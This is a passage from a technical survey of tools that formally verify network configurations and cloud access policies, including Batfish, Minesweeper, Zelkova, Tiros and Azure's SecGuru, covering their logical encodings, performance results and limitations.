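An address translator's BDD needs a second copy of the 96 address and port bits to relate each old header to a new one. The engine uses this copy only on the translator's edge, then erases the old header. Typical SMT encodings instead double the variables of the whole analysis for each translator.

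Batfish can also follow replies through a stateful firewall. It first traces sets of packets forward, and uses the sets that reach the firewall to work out which connections could be open. It then adds edges to its graph that let matching replies through and runs the analysis in the other direction.

### From hours to minutes

On NET1, a campus network from the 2015 study, the new version generated the data plane 1,500 times faster than the original and verified it 12 times faster. Both figures come from this network alone, because the original code could not handle the features of the other ten. NET1 is also smaller than its 75 devices suggest, since 54 of its 75 nodes in the 2015 study were stand-ins for departments and internet providers.

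The developers then timed the new version on all 11 networks, using a laptop. These are the results for five of them:

| Network | Devices | Parsing | Data plane generation | Building the packet graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NET1, campus | 75 | 11.1 s | 6.1 s | 4.1 s |
| NET2, data centre | 124 | 4.9 s | 4.8 s | 0.8 s |
| NET7, backbone | 244 | 13.5 s | 11.9 s | 1.4 s |
| NET9, backbone and data centres | 1,095 | 16.6 s | 11.9 s | 1.7 s |
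| NET11, data centre | 2,735 | 71.6 s | 200.6 s | 19.0 s |

For NET11, which has nearly 16 million routes, finding which sources can reach a given destination took about 53 milliseconds once the steps in the table were complete. The whole analysis, including 100 such queries, therefore takes about five minutes. NET2 is larger than NET1 but faster to analyse, because data centres tend to have simpler routing policies.

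Five minutes is short enough to check every change a team of engineers makes. But Batfish computes each data plane from scratch, so one laptop could check only about 12 changes an hour on NET11. NetPlumber can update its results in milliseconds once it has the tables. When Batfish parses a new snapshot, it already skips files that have not changed. Brown and colleagues suggest reusing the previous result for routes too, but they warn that working out what to recompute takes care.

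### How engineers use it

Halperin (2019), one of Batfish's developers, lists configuration files as the only required input in slides for a talk to network operators. Link states and route announcements are optional, so Batfish can run without data from the live network.

One engineer used Batfish to plan a change in how a network connected to its internet provider, expecting to edit two border devices. The routes Batfish computed showed that routing policies on other devices interacted with the change in ways the engineer had not expected. After several more attempts, the engineer found a correct change, which covered ten devices. The engineer told the developers that Batfish had saved days of difficult debugging on a live network. This is a single anecdote, but the two-device plan could have looked complete to someone reading the configuration files.

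Organisations that generate their configurations automatically can run Batfish on every proposed change, and they tend to check where packets will go. When Brown and colleagues wrote, most organisations still configured their networks by hand and relied more on simple checks, such as whether every filter list that a file refers to exists. Such a check would have caught the typing error on Net1. Engineers who work by hand may not write out the exact change until they type it into a router, in which case Batfish can't check it beforehand.

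Many teams also run Batfish regularly on the configuration already in use, even if they check changes before deployment. This finds changes that someone made outside the normal process, which happens in most networks. The checks always find errors in old networks, but engineers often fix only the dangerous ones, because a repair can cause new problems.

Some engineers have begun to design networks so that Batfish can analyse them more easily. One avoided a common way of connecting BGP routers because Batfish took longer to compute routes for that design, and reasoned that the real network would take longer to settle on its routes too. Batfish's developers say this was true in that case but may not be in general.

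Batfish has remained active, but there is little evidence about how many networks depend on it. Brown and colleagues counted more than 1,700 members in its online discussion groups, and Oracle's cloud uses it to analyse customers' virtual networks. The Linux Foundation's *Network Configuration Management Frameworks* (2025) lists 401 contributors from 43 organisations. Batfish's *Releases* lists a July 2025 version of its Python client, and an unofficial copy of Batfish's project page dates the main program's last update to 11 January 2026.

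### One environment or all of them

Batfish checks every packet, but only in the one environment that the operator supplied, so the choice of environment can determine whether it finds a fault. The Net1 study exposed the typing error because the stand-ins for the departments announced every route that the university's filters would accept, including routes to other departments' addresses. If the stand-ins had announced only their own addresses, the missing filter would not have changed the tables.

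Testing the environments one by one soon becomes impractical. Net1 has 199 possible single failures but 19,701 possible pairs, and listing everything a neighbouring network might announce is not practical either.

*A General Approach to Network Configuration Verification* (Beckett, Gupta and colleagues, 2017) presents Minesweeper, a tool that puts all the environments into one SMT formula. For each link, the formula has a record of the route that might cross it, with variables for details such as the route's cost and whether it exists. A filter becomes a condition that connects the records on either side of it. A router's chosen route must equal one of the routes it receives, and the router must not prefer any of the others. Each link also has a variable for whether it has failed. The solver can assign any values to the announcements from neighbouring networks.

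If N is this description of the network and P is the property, the solver looks for values that satisfy

N ∧ ¬P

Any solution consists of a packet, an environment and a set of routes that together violate the property. To check the network against up to k failures, the operator adds the condition that at most k of the failure variables equal 1, and the solver searches all the combinations of failures together.

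The formula has to describe the whole network at once because routes compete with each other. Beckett and colleagues illustrate this with two routers, R1 and R2, and three neighbouring networks that all announce a route to the same destination. N1 connects to R1, while N2 and N3 connect to R2. R1 ranks the routes in the order N2, N1, N3, and R2 ranks them in the order N3, N2, N1. The operator asks whether a third router, which gets its routes from R1, will send its traffic out through N1.

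If an analysis considers only N1's route, the answer is yes. If it also considers N2's route, the answer is no, because R2 passes that route to R1, which prefers it to N1's. If it considers N3's route as well, the answer is yes again, because R2 chooses N3's route and passes that on instead, and R1 ranks it below N1's.

The team ran Minesweeper on 152 networks, each with 2 to 25 routers, that a large cloud provider had used for years. It checked four properties that the team expected such networks to satisfy and found 120 violations. In 67 of them, a neighbouring network could announce a route that diverted traffic away from the address engineers use to manage a router. Batfish would find this only if someone thought to include that announcement in the environment. Another 29 were differences between the ACLs of routers that should have been alike, possibly from copying errors. The other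 24 involved traffic that the network dropped deep inside instead of at its edge, and most of these were merely wasteful. No network violated the fourth property, that a single failure never changes which routers can reach each other.

Nearly all the checks on these networks took less than a second. For larger tests, the team generated artificial data centres with up to 405 routers, and the slowest checks took just under five minutes. Without simplifications to the formula, the checks would have taken up to 460 times as long. Because the formula follows a single packet, the most effective simplification tests that packet's destination address directly instead of giving every route its own 32-bit address.

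Because Minesweeper follows a single packet, some common designs take more computation to check. Routers within one organisation often use BGP to pass outside routes to each other, and two of them can do this only if packets can travel between them. Minesweeper therefore has to work out the paths of those packets too, which takes an extra copy of the network for every router that uses BGP in this way. The 2017 version also did not model devices that change a packet's header, so it could not handle address translators, which Batfish's BDD engine can handle.

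Minesweeper models every stable state that routing can settle into, including both outcomes for the two border routers that each prefer the other's route. Because it models only stable states, it cannot detect a violation that occurs while routers are still exchanging routes. If a network's routing never settles, the formula has no solution, which is also the result when a property holds.

Allowing every possible announcement can also produce violations that depend on announcements no neighbour would ever send, unless the operator adds conditions to exclude them. The team tested Minesweeper by comparing its results with Batfish's, but both tools use the same parser, so the comparison will not reveal errors in how the parser reads a configuration.

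## How does Zelkova prove what an access policy permits?

Zelkova translates an access policy into a logical formula and uses SMT solvers to determine which requests the policy allows. Header space analysis and Batfish follow packets, but a request that reaches a cloud storage service may still be refused, because the service checks every request against its access policies before returning a file. Amazon Web Services (AWS) built Zelkova for its own policy language. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes, Bolignano et al., 2018) describes the language and the tool.

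### How AWS decides on a request

A policy is a list of statements. Each statement allows or denies requests, and names the principals, actions and resources it applies to. It can also set conditions, such as requiring the request to come from certain addresses. A request has one principal p, one action a and one resource r, plus context such as the sender's address. A statement matches the request if it names p, a and r and all its conditions hold.

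AWS allows a request if at least one allow statement matches it and no deny statement does. The order of the statements makes no difference, unlike in an ACL. If A1, A2 and so on are the allow statements and D1, D2 and so on are the deny statements, the policy becomes

(A1 ∨ A2 ∨ …) ∧ ¬(D1 ∨ D2 ∨ …)

and each statement becomes

(p = p1 ∨ p = p2 ∨ …) ∧ (a = a1 ∨ a = a2 ∨ …) ∧ (r = r1 ∨ r = r2 ∨ …) ∧ C1 ∧ C2 ∧ …

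where p1, a1, r1 and so on are the names on the statement's lists and C1, C2 and so on are its conditions. The example company's bucket policy has a single allow statement. Its formula is true only if p is the web server's identity, a is reading, r is a file in the bucket and the connection is encrypted.

### The exam and its answers

Backes and colleagues illustrate the method with two policies for a university bucket called cs240, which holds an exam and its answers. Both policies are about getObject, the action of reading a file. Policy X lets students read the exam and lets teaching assistants read the exam and the answers. Policy Y lets everybody read everything in the bucket, except that students can't read the answers. Leaving out the action, which is the same throughout, the formulas are

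X = (p = students ∧ r = Exam) ∨ (p = tas ∧ (r = Exam ∨ r = Answer))

Y = (r is in cs240) ∧ ¬(p = students ∧ r = Answer)

Zelkova's central operation checks whether one policy is no more permissive than another. X passes this test against Y if Y allows every request that X allows, meaning the formula X ⇒ Y is true for all values of p, a and r. The solver searches for an exception, a request that satisfies X ∧ ¬Y. None exists, because X lets students read only the exam, which Y also permits, and Y's deny statement doesn't apply to teaching assistants.

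In the other direction, the solver searches for a request that satisfies Y ∧ ¬X, and many requests do. For example, a student can read ClassRoster.pdf if someone puts that file in the bucket. The deny statement covers only students, so the bucket is publicly readable and a stranger can read the answers. A student could read them too by sending the request under any other identity.

Together, the two tests show whether the first policy is less permissive than the second, more permissive, equivalent or incomparable. In 2018 Zelkova returned only this verdict. The solver had to find a counterexample to reject Y ⇒ X, but Backes and colleagues listed showing it to the user as future work.

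### Properties written as policies

The same comparison can check a policy against a property, because the property can be written as a policy too. Suppose the university wants people to read its files only from its own cloud network, vpc-111bbb222. The administrator writes a reference policy B with two allow statements:

- anyone may use getObject on any resource, if the request comes from vpc-111bbb222
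- anyone may use any other action on any resource

This is an upper-bound property, and a policy P satisfies it if P ⇒ B holds. Any counterexample must be a getObject request from outside the network, because B allows everything else. Policy Y fails because it lets anyone read the files from anywhere. Without B's second statement, the check would also reject policies because they let people upload files, which the property doesn't restrict.

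For a lower-bound property, the reference policy L specifies the access that must stay allowed, and Zelkova checks that L ⇒ P. The example company's L would let the web server read the bucket over an encrypted connection. Amazon GuardDuty, a threat-detection service, uses this check to confirm that a new user's policy grants the permissions GuardDuty needs.

In an example from AWS, the owner of a public bucket fixes its policy by adding a deny statement. Zelkova then proves that the new policy is less permissive than a reference policy, so the bucket is no longer listed as public.

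The comparison doesn't measure how much more permissive Y is than X. Zelkova's result would be the same whether Y exposed one extra file or a million. Eiers, Sankaran and colleagues (2022) measure the difference in *Quantifying Permissiveness of Access Control Policies* by using a solver to count the requests each policy allows. D'Antoni and colleagues at AWS later reported that Quacky, a tool that counts requests this way, took more than 100 seconds on average for simple policies.

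### Wildcards and address ranges

Names in a policy can contain the wildcards *, which stands for any number of characters, and ?, which stands for exactly one. For simple patterns, Zelkova uses plain string tests. For example, a name matches cs2\*/Exam\* if it begins with "cs2" and contains "/Exam".

These tests can accept a string that doesn't match when parts of the pattern overlap. The string "abc" begins with "ab" and ends with "bc", but it doesn't match ab\*bc, which needs two b's. Zelkova therefore adds a condition that excludes "abc". With more than two asterisks, the tests also don't check the order of the middle parts. For a\*b\*c\*d, they would accept "acbd", even though the c comes before the b. Zelkova converts such patterns, and any that contain a question mark, into regular expressions, a standard notation for text patterns that can specify order.

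In *How Stedi Uses Automated Reasoning for Access Control Policy Verification*, Jeon, Conijn and Tcholakov (2023) describe the same problem, which they met when they rebuilt part of Zelkova's method for Stedi, a software company that runs on AWS. Simple tests might accept "ss" as a match for s\*s\*s\*s, which needs at least four s's. They used regular expressions for all wildcards instead, which is simpler but slower.

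Address ranges become operations on bits. The range 11.22.33.0/24 contains all addresses whose first 24 bits are those of 11.22.33. In hexadecimal, where each pair of digits stands for eight bits, the condition is

address AND FFFFFF00 = 0B162100

The AND clears the last eight bits, which may have any value. The larger range 11.22.0.0/16 becomes

address AND FFFF0000 = 0B160000

Every address that satisfies the first equation also satisfies the second, so the solver can prove that narrowing a condition from the larger range to the smaller one allows no new addresses.

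### Why most answers come quickly

Wildcards make Zelkova's problem PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems solvable with memory that grows only polynomially with the input. No known method is fast in every case. The problem is hard because a program looking for a string that matches some patterns and avoids others may have to track its position in all of them at once. Ten patterns with 20 positions each have 20^10, or about 10 trillion, combinations of positions.

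Real policies rarely come close to this. Backes and colleagues timed one million randomly selected questions, and Zelkova answered 99% of them within 160 milliseconds, including the time to read the policy and build the formula. They found that when no request satisfied a formula, the simple string tests already contradicted each other, so the solver never had to work through the complicated patterns.

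Some short questions are still hard for general solvers. Two leading solvers, Z3 and CVC4, failed to determine whether any string matches ab\*b\*b\*b but not a\*b\*b\*b. No such string exists, because any string with the four b's that the first pattern requires also has the three that the second requires. For such cases, the team built Z3Automata, an extension that converts each pattern into a simple machine that reads a string one character at a time.

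Zelkova runs its solvers in parallel and takes the first answer. In a sample of one million formulas that some request satisfied, the Z3Automata solver was the fastest on only 525, but on many of those the other solvers would never have finished. If Zelkova can't handle part of a policy, or if its solvers run out of time, it returns "unknown".

When Zelkova returns no answer, the service that uses it still has to decide what to do. *A billion SMT queries a day* (Rungta, 2022) reports that S3 Block Public Access, a feature that stops customers from exposing their buckets by mistake, treats a bucket as public if the solvers time out. This is the safe choice for secrecy, but it can lock out people who should have access. It also means that a software update can change the result for an unchanged policy.

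Rungta's team ran into this risk when it tried to replace CVC4 with its successor, cvc5. In a test on about 15,000 queries, cvc5 solved some that CVC4 could not, but timed out on others that CVC4 had solved. The timeouts occurred because a simplification rule had been switched off in cvc5. Even after the developers restored the rule, CVC4 was twice as fast on many easy queries, so the team kept both solvers.

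In 2018, Zelkova handled between a few million and tens of millions of questions a day. The abstract of *Zelkova*, a later talk about running the tool, reports more than a billion SMT queries a day. Whalen's *SAT and SMT Solving at Cloud Scale* gives the same figure for all of Amazon's uses of such solvers, including checks on code and hardware. *How academic collaboration delivers real-world security to Amazon customers*, an article about the cvc5 project, reports about a billion checks a day across AWS. These totals count different things, so they don't show exactly how much Zelkova's own use has grown.

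### A condition that leaves a queue open

A condition can look like a restriction without being one. Backes and colleagues give an example from Amazon SQS, a service that holds messages in a queue until another program collects them. The policy lets any principal send messages to a queue, on the condition that the request's source is a particular topic (a channel that passes on messages), called mytopic. As a formula, the condition is

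the source field exists ∧ source = mytopic

A second version of the policy puts the word ForAllValues in front of the condition. In AWS's language, this means that if the request has a source field, its value must be mytopic:

the source field exists ⇒ source = mytopic

An implication is true whenever its first part is false, so a request with no source field meets the condition.

| Source field in the request | Plain condition | With ForAllValues |
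|---|---|---|
| mytopic | allowed | allowed |
| something else | denied | denied |
| missing | denied | allowed |

Any principal can therefore send a message to the queue with a request that has no source field. Zelkova's built-in check reports the first policy as closed to the world and the second as open.

### What counts as public

The verdict "not public" depends on a definition of "public" that AWS had to choose. Amazon Science's *A decade of mathematical certainty* says Zelkova powers tools including S3 Block Public Access. This feature needs a definition that matches what customers mean by "public" and is exact enough to use in a proof. Customers should also be able to turn the feature on with one click, so the definition can't depend on information about whom they trust.

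*Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control Policies* (D'Antoni, Gacek and colleagues, 2024) explains the solution. AWS assumes that a customer who names a specific account, network or user in a policy trusts it. The check removes the parts of the policy that grant access only to these trusted parties. If the rest still allows at least one request, the policy is public.

IP addresses don't fit this scheme. A single company may own a block such as 19.0.0.0/8, which contains 2^24, or 16,777,216, addresses. If the check counted every address as untrusted, it would label many private buckets public. But a customer could open a bucket to the whole internet by listing hundreds of blocks, so the check can't count every listed block as trusted either. After talking to customers, AWS decided to classify a policy as public if it still allows access from more than 2^24 addresses after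 the check removes the parts for other trusted parties.

A bucket can therefore be open to 16 million addresses and still count as "not public". Suppose the example company wants to let its whole range, 203.0.113.0/24, read the bucket, but someone types 203.0.0.0/8 instead. The policy then admits exactly 2^24 addresses instead of 256. That number doesn't exceed the limit, so the check accepts the policy.

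To apply the definition, Zelkova has to count addresses, which SMT solvers don't normally do. D'Antoni and colleagues get around this by grouping addresses that the policy treats alike, much as network verifiers group packets. In their example, the policy has four statements about a bucket:

- anyone in account 444455556666 may use it from 201.0.0.0/7
- a user named Alice may use it from 14.0.0.0/7
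- a user named Bob may use it from 20.0.0.0/7
- nobody may use it from 14.0.0.0/8

The check removes the first statement because AWS assigns account numbers, which makes the account a trusted party. AWS doesn't assign user names, so Alice and Bob stay. The ranges in the remaining statements give three groups of addresses that matter:

| Group | Number of addresses | Does the policy allow any request? |
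|---|---|---|
| 14.0.0.0/8 | 2^24 | no, the last statement denies them all |
| 15.0.0.0/8 | 2^24 | yes, from Alice |
| 20.0.0.0/7 | 2^25 | yes, from Bob |

The solver only has to test one address from each group and add up the sizes of the groups that the policy allows. The total is 2^24 + 2^25, or about 50 million addresses, so the policy is public.

Some solvers can't combine strings with arithmetic. For these, the team works out in advance which combinations of groups would exceed the limit. In this example, the third group alone would exceed it, as would the first two together. The solver then only has to check whether the policy allows every group in at least one of these combinations.

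The team tested both versions on 700,000 policies that mention IP addresses, with the three-second limit that AWS uses in production. The version with arithmetic timed out on 13 policies and the version without it on 7. Both took 8 milliseconds on average.

### Several policies at once

A proof about one policy may not show what a principal can do, because AWS often evaluates several policies for the same request. A bucket can have a policy listing who may use it, and a role (an identity that users and programs can take on temporarily) can have one listing what it may use. An organisation can also set limits for all its accounts.

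*Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2025) shows why checking these policies separately with Zelkova is not enough. In its example, a role called Ace in account 111 tries to read a bucket in account 222.

| Case | Bucket's policy | Ace's policy | AWS's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | lets account 111 read | none | denied |
| B | none | lets Ace read | denied |
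| C | lets account 111 read | lets Ace read | allowed |

In case C, the bucket's owner trusts account 111 as a whole, and the account's administrator passes that access on to Ace. The bucket's policy names only the account, so when Zelkova checks that policy alone, it finds that the policy doesn't allow a request from Ace. Zelkova reaches the same result in case B, where the bucket has no policy. Ace's own policy allows the request in both cases. The pair of verdicts is therefore the same in B and C, but AWS denies the request in B and allows it in C, so no rule for combining the verdicts can get both cases right.

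Barnett and colleagues solve this by checking the bucket's policy twice, once with Ace as the principal and once with the account. If no policy denies the request, AWS allows it when

Ace's policy allows Ace ∧ (the bucket's policy allows Ace ∨ the bucket's policy allows account 111)

IAM-MultiPolicyAnalyzer builds such formulas for any combination of policies, using Zelkova to translate each policy. The team tested the model against AWS's real authorization engine on about 1,500 combinations, and the two agreed every time. The team tested only how policies combine and assumed that Zelkova translates each individual policy correctly.

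The tool answers 99% of requests within 349 milliseconds. When the paper appeared, it was an internal service for Amazon's teams. Before changing the limits that apply to a whole organisation, one team uses it to check that the new limits don't permit access that should never be allowed (an upper bound) and don't cut off permissions the organisation's applications need (a lower bound).

### Chains of roles

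Even the combined policies describe only what each role can do now. Some permissions let a role become another role or change a policy, so access can grow in several steps. Xu, Guo and colleagues give an example with three roles in *Cloud Resource Protection via Automated Security Property Reasoning* (2024). R1 can take on R2, R2 can take on R3, and R3 can attach new policies to R1. Anyone who holds R1 can go through R2 to R3 and give R1 any permissions, including an administrator's. A proof that R1 can't read a certain database would be correct under the current policies, but its conclusion might become false as soon as someone attaches a new policy to R1.

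The team's tool, Security Invariants, finds these chains by taking a snapshot of all the resources in an account and building a graph with each resource as a node. Zelkova determines which nodes to connect, for example by checking whether R1's policies let it take on R2. A second program, Apache Jena, then searches the graph for forbidden patterns.

Xu and colleagues show that checking even a simple rule for one resource may require looking at others. AWS wants every production bucket to have a log of its use, stored in another bucket. If the rule applied to that second bucket, it would need a third for its own log, and so on without end. The tool therefore has to check whether a bucket stores logs for other resources before it reports that the bucket has no log of its own.

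AWS uses the tool to review its own services before launch, and the tool can analyse more than 600 million resources in 24 hours. The engineers who build a service must fix each problem it reports or show that the problem is harmless. They rejected 7% of the reports. Most of these concerned risks that something else already prevented, or resources that existed only for testing. Of all reports, 0.1% were wrong. These figures don't show how many real risks the tool missed.

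Stedi avoids searching for chains by copying its organisation-wide policies into each customer's account. Jeon and colleagues then only need to examine the roles in that account. This works because Stedi controls how its accounts are set up.

### Would simpler checks do?

In *Stop Guessing and Start Proving*, a talk at a cloud-security conference, Kaushik (2022) argued that automated reasoning and formal guarantees are likely unnecessary for working out what an access policy permits. Kaushik, a student and an intern at a cloud-security start-up, had helped build a simplified version of Zelkova, and still encouraged organisations to adopt such tools, particularly for checking policies before deployment.

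Amazon's own results partly support the objection. D'Antoni and colleagues label about 72% of their 700,000 checks "trivial", apparently because simplifying the policy settled them without a solver. In the 2018 study, whenever Zelkova proved that no request could get through, simple string tests were enough to show it.

A text search for policies that let in every principal would give more mixed results on the examples above. It would catch policy Y, which exposes the exam answers, but it would also flag both versions of the queue policy, including the safe one. It would keep flagging AWS's repaired bucket too, because the new deny statement leaves the old allow statement in place.

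An engineer could refine the search to ignore statements with a condition. The search would then accept both queue policies, including the open one, until someone added a rule about ForAllValues. It would also accept a condition that lists the address ranges 0.0.0.0/1 and 128.0.0.0/1, which together contain every IPv4 address. A short program could handle either case without a solver, but only after someone had thought of it. Zelkova can find the open queue from the meaning of ForAllValues, without a rule for that particular mistake.

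A solver can't find a fault in a part of the policy that the formula leaves out. Stedi's analyser ignores conditions and can't read policies attached to resources, so it would miss the fault in the queue that a simple rule about ForAllValues would catch. It did find a role the team hadn't expected, which could read but not write files in any bucket. On 1,000 randomly generated policies, it answered 90% of questions in under 265 milliseconds, though some took more than 10 seconds.

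IAMSpy, a tool that Jones, a security consultant, helped present, also uses a solver to prove whether a given identity can perform an action on a resource. Backes et al. and Xu et al. both criticise tools that only match patterns in a policy's text, but neither group measured how many real faults such tools miss.

Kaushik also argued that Zelkova makes broad specifications difficult to write because it expresses properties by comparing one policy with another. For example, the university's rule about its own network concerns only reading files, but it needs a second statement about every other action.

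## How do cloud providers prove reachability in networks of their size?

Cloud providers have to check both the virtual networks their customers set up and the physical networks they run underneath, which can contain more than 100,000 routers. Amazon's Tiros analyses each customer's virtual network as a whole. Microsoft and Alibaba have had to divide up the work of checking their physical networks, and they do so in different ways.

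### A virtual network as a set of facts

Tiros determines whether packets can get through a virtual network on AWS. *Reachability Analysis for AWS-based Networks* (Backes, Bayless and colleagues, 2019) describes how Tiros combines a specification, a snapshot and a query into one logical formula. The specification, which is the same for every customer, states how AWS's components behave, for example how a route table directs traffic or how a load balancer spreads it. The snapshot lists one customer's components and their settings. These include the route tables, so Tiros, unlike Batfish, doesn't have to simulate routing protocols.

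In the Datalog version, the specification has more than 240 rules. One pair of rules defines when someone can get from one instance (a virtual machine) to another by SSH, possibly with stops in between. With shortened names, the rules are

tunnel(x, y) ← ssh(x, y)

tunnel(x, z) ← tunnel(x, y) ∧ tunnel(y, z)

The arrow means "if". The snapshot supplies facts, such as which instance belongs to which subnet (a block of addresses within the virtual network).

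Tiros sends no packets, so a customer can use it to check a network that is too large to probe or a design that hasn't been built. Before deploying new network designs, the hedge fund Bridgewater Associates uses it to prove that they contain no path an attacker could use to take data out.

### Every open path from the internet

Backes and colleagues test Tiros with the query "list all open paths from the Internet to any instance". Suppose the example company runs its web server and database as two instances. The firewall rule then belongs to the database's security group, a set of firewall rules that AWS applies to an instance. The gateway discards packets from the internet whose source address is one of the company's own.

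One of Tiros's encodings turns the network into a graph in which each component is a node and each possible step between components is an edge. The header is a set of variables for the addresses, ports and protocol, and conditions on the header switch edges off. For this network, the main conditions are

source is in 203.0.113.0/24 ⇒ ¬edge(internet, gateway)

destination ≠ 203.0.113.10 ⇒ ¬edge(gateway, web server)

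destination ≠ 203.0.113.20 ∨ source ≠ 203.0.113.10 ∨ port ≠ 5432 ⇒ ¬edge(gateway, database)

Tiros adds a start node connected to the internet and an end node connected to both instances, then uses the solver to find a packet header for which a path from start to end is open. The solver finds the path internet → gateway → web server, with 203.0.113.10 as the destination. Tiros then searches for a different path. The only candidate leads to the database, but it needs a source address of 203.0.113.10, which the condition on the gateway rules out. The solver determines that no other path exists, so the list has one entry.

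Even if the list has only one entry, someone on the internet could still reach the database by taking over the web server and opening a new connection from there. To find chains of connections like this, the query needs a recursive rule like the one for SSH.

Amazon Inspector, a service that looks for security weaknesses in customers' systems, runs six reachability checks based on Tiros. Bayless, Backes and colleagues report in *Debugging Network Reachability with Blocked Paths* that since 2018 these checks have identified instance ports that are accessible from outside the virtual network.

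### Three engines

The team wrote a separate encoding for each of three engines because the engines have different strengths. Soufflé, a Datalog engine, handles queries about reachability and also about configuration, such as whether any instance in a certain subnet is tagged "Bastion". MonoSAT is an SMT solver with built-in support for paths in graphs, and Tiros uses it only for reachability. Vampire proves theorems in first-order logic, which can express statements about all the objects in a network.

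Vampire was too slow. A network has long lists of possible values, and the encoding has to state that every object is one of the items on its list. This produces very long formulas, which provers of this type handle badly. The team timed the other two on 10,000 randomly selected snapshots that Inspector had evaluated in December 2018:

| Time per snapshot | Soufflé | MonoSAT |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest | 4.1 s | 0.8 s |
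| Median | 5.1 s | 1.4 s |
| 90th percentile | 5.5 s | 1.8 s |
| Slowest | 45.1 s | 2.6 s |

The results were less clear on larger, artificial networks. In most of these tests, Soufflé could list all open paths for 10,000 instances but never for 100,000, while MonoSAT usually could handle 100,000. But on one network with 10,000 instances, MonoSAT took almost an hour and Soufflé only 81 seconds. That network had a vast number of paths, and MonoSAT requires a new solver call for each one. Soufflé spent more than half of its time compiling the query, which AWS can avoid in practice by storing compiled queries.

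### Why a packet can't get through

A customer whose web server can't reach its database needs to know what to change. A packet trace stops at the first obstacle, so the customer may remove that one and then find another. VPC Reachability Analyzer, which AWS released in December 2020, uses Tiros's model to show all the obstacles on a path at once. The result, which Bayless and colleagues call a blocked path, runs from source to destination and marks each setting that would have to change to open it.

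When no path exists, the constraints that describe the network and the query contradict each other. The tool looks for a minimal correction subset, a set of constraints whose removal ends the contradiction. If F is the full set of constraints, then C is a minimal correction subset when

F \ C is satisfiable, and for every c in C, (F \ C) ∪ {c} is not

so every constraint in C has to go. Customers can't change everything in the model, so the tool sorts the constraints into three groups. U contains the customer's own settings, such as routes and firewall rules. N contains rules that AWS fixes, such as one that normally stops customers from redirecting traffic addressed to their own virtual network. H contains the query itself and technical details of the encoding, which the tool never removes.

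The tool first checks whether H and N contradict each other without any of the customer's settings. If they do, it removes as few constraints from N as it needs to, and later shows the path only as far as the first obstacle that the customer can't change. In either case, it then removes a minimal set of constraints from U, solves what remains to get a path, and marks where each removed constraint blocks that path.

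In one example, an instance without a public address can't reach the internet. One blocked path goes straight to the internet gateway. To open it, the customer would have to give the instance a public address and change its security group to allow outbound traffic. A longer path, through an address translator that already has a public address, lacks only a route. A customer who wants to keep the instance private can reject the direct path and ask for one that uses the translator. The tool can't determine which path the customer wants, so it shows the whole path before anyone changes a setting.

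Bayless and colleagues say their method finds the path with the fewest obstacles, but their own example casts doubt on this. They expect the tool to suggest the direct path first, although it has two obstacles and the longer path has only one. A set of obstacles can be minimal, meaning that none can be dropped from it, even if a smaller set exists elsewhere.

The team tested the tool on 1,000 real queries about unreachable destinations. Finding that no path existed took 2.1 seconds on average, and finding a blocked path took another 0.3 seconds. That second step took at least 6.6 seconds for the slowest 1% of queries.

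The analysis found a complete blocked path for 63.2% of the queries and a partial one for 7.4%. It found no path for the other 29.4%, mostly because the customer had named endpoints in two unconnected networks, a case the service detects separately. Of the complete paths, 60% had a single obstacle and 97% had at most three.

### Azure's check on every router

Microsoft has used a tool called SecGuru to check ACLs in its Azure cloud since 2013. According to *Checking Cloud Contracts in Microsoft Azure* (Bjørner and Jayaraman, 2015), SecGuru translates each ACL into a formula over the bits of the packet header and uses the solver Z3 to compare it with contracts, which are properties that Microsoft's engineers want the network to have. One contract is that customers' machines can reach the DNS ports on DNS servers (which look up internet names). Another is that customers' machines can't reach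 the SSH ports on management devices.

SecGuru runs after every router update and once a day. In 2015 that came to more than 40,000 checks a month, each taking between 150 and 600 milliseconds. While Microsoft was building new data centres, the tool raised about one alert a day, and a typical alert covered about 16,000 wrongly treated addresses.

The same formulas can show what an edit to an ACL would change. A packet that one version permits and the other drops satisfies

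ACL1 ⊕ ACL2

where ⊕ means that exactly one of the two is true. If no packet satisfies the formula, the versions are equivalent. SecGuru groups the differences into compact ranges so that engineers can read them. Microsoft used it to cut an old corporate ACL from about 3,000 rules to 1,000 without causing an outage.

The team later extended the tool to forwarding tables. Azure's data centres are built in layers. Each rack of machines has a router, the rack routers connect to a layer of cluster routers above them, and another layer connects the clusters. Every router therefore has a known job. For a rack router, one contract is

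for every address d and next hop n: d is outside the cluster ∧ the router sends d to n ⇒ n is in the layer above

Another contract requires two routers in the same layer of a cluster to treat that cluster's addresses identically. Each contract of the first kind covers one router's table, so the tool can check it without data from the rest of the network.

*Validating datacenters at scale* (Jayaraman, Bjørner and colleagues, 2019) reports that Azure derives such contracts automatically from the network's architecture, and that a tool called RCDC checks them in parallel without maintaining a snapshot of the whole network. Tables collected from thousands of routers while routes are changing may come from different moments, so a snapshot built from them can show a loop that never existed. Checking each table separately avoids this problem.

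Microsoft says its checks now cover hundreds of thousands of routers and trillions of network paths within minutes. The checks examine the tables that the routers are actually using, so they find faulty hardware, software bugs and mistakes that engineers make while fixing other problems, as well as configuration errors.

### When local checks are enough

Checking each router separately proves a property of the whole network only if the local properties together imply it. Suppose a machine in cluster A sends a packet to a machine in cluster B. The contract above makes the rack router send it up to a cluster router. If similar contracts cover the other layers, the cluster router sends it up again, the router above sends it down to cluster B, and a cluster router there sends it down to the right rack. The packet can't loop, because it never goes up after it starts going down. As long as each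 router on the way has a working next hop, the packet arrives after crossing four links between routers. Engineers need to make this argument only once for the design. After that, the work of checking grows with the number of routers rather than the number of paths.

The example company can split its upper-bound property in the same way. One local check confirms that the gateway discards packets from the internet that have an inside source address, and another confirms that the database's filter admits only the web server's address. Together they prove that no packet from the internet reaches the database. But if someone adds a second gateway that doesn't discard such packets, both checks still pass even though the property fails. The split depends on the network's layout, so the company also has to check that the layout hasn't changed.

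Bjørner and Jayaraman acknowledge that their contracts don't carry over to arbitrary networks. Local contracts can also be stricter than their goal requires. A router that sends packets by an unusual route breaks its contract even if every packet arrives. This strictness is useful in Azure because several routers usually share each job. All but one could be wrong without any customer noticing until the correct one went offline.

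### Alibaba's irregular network

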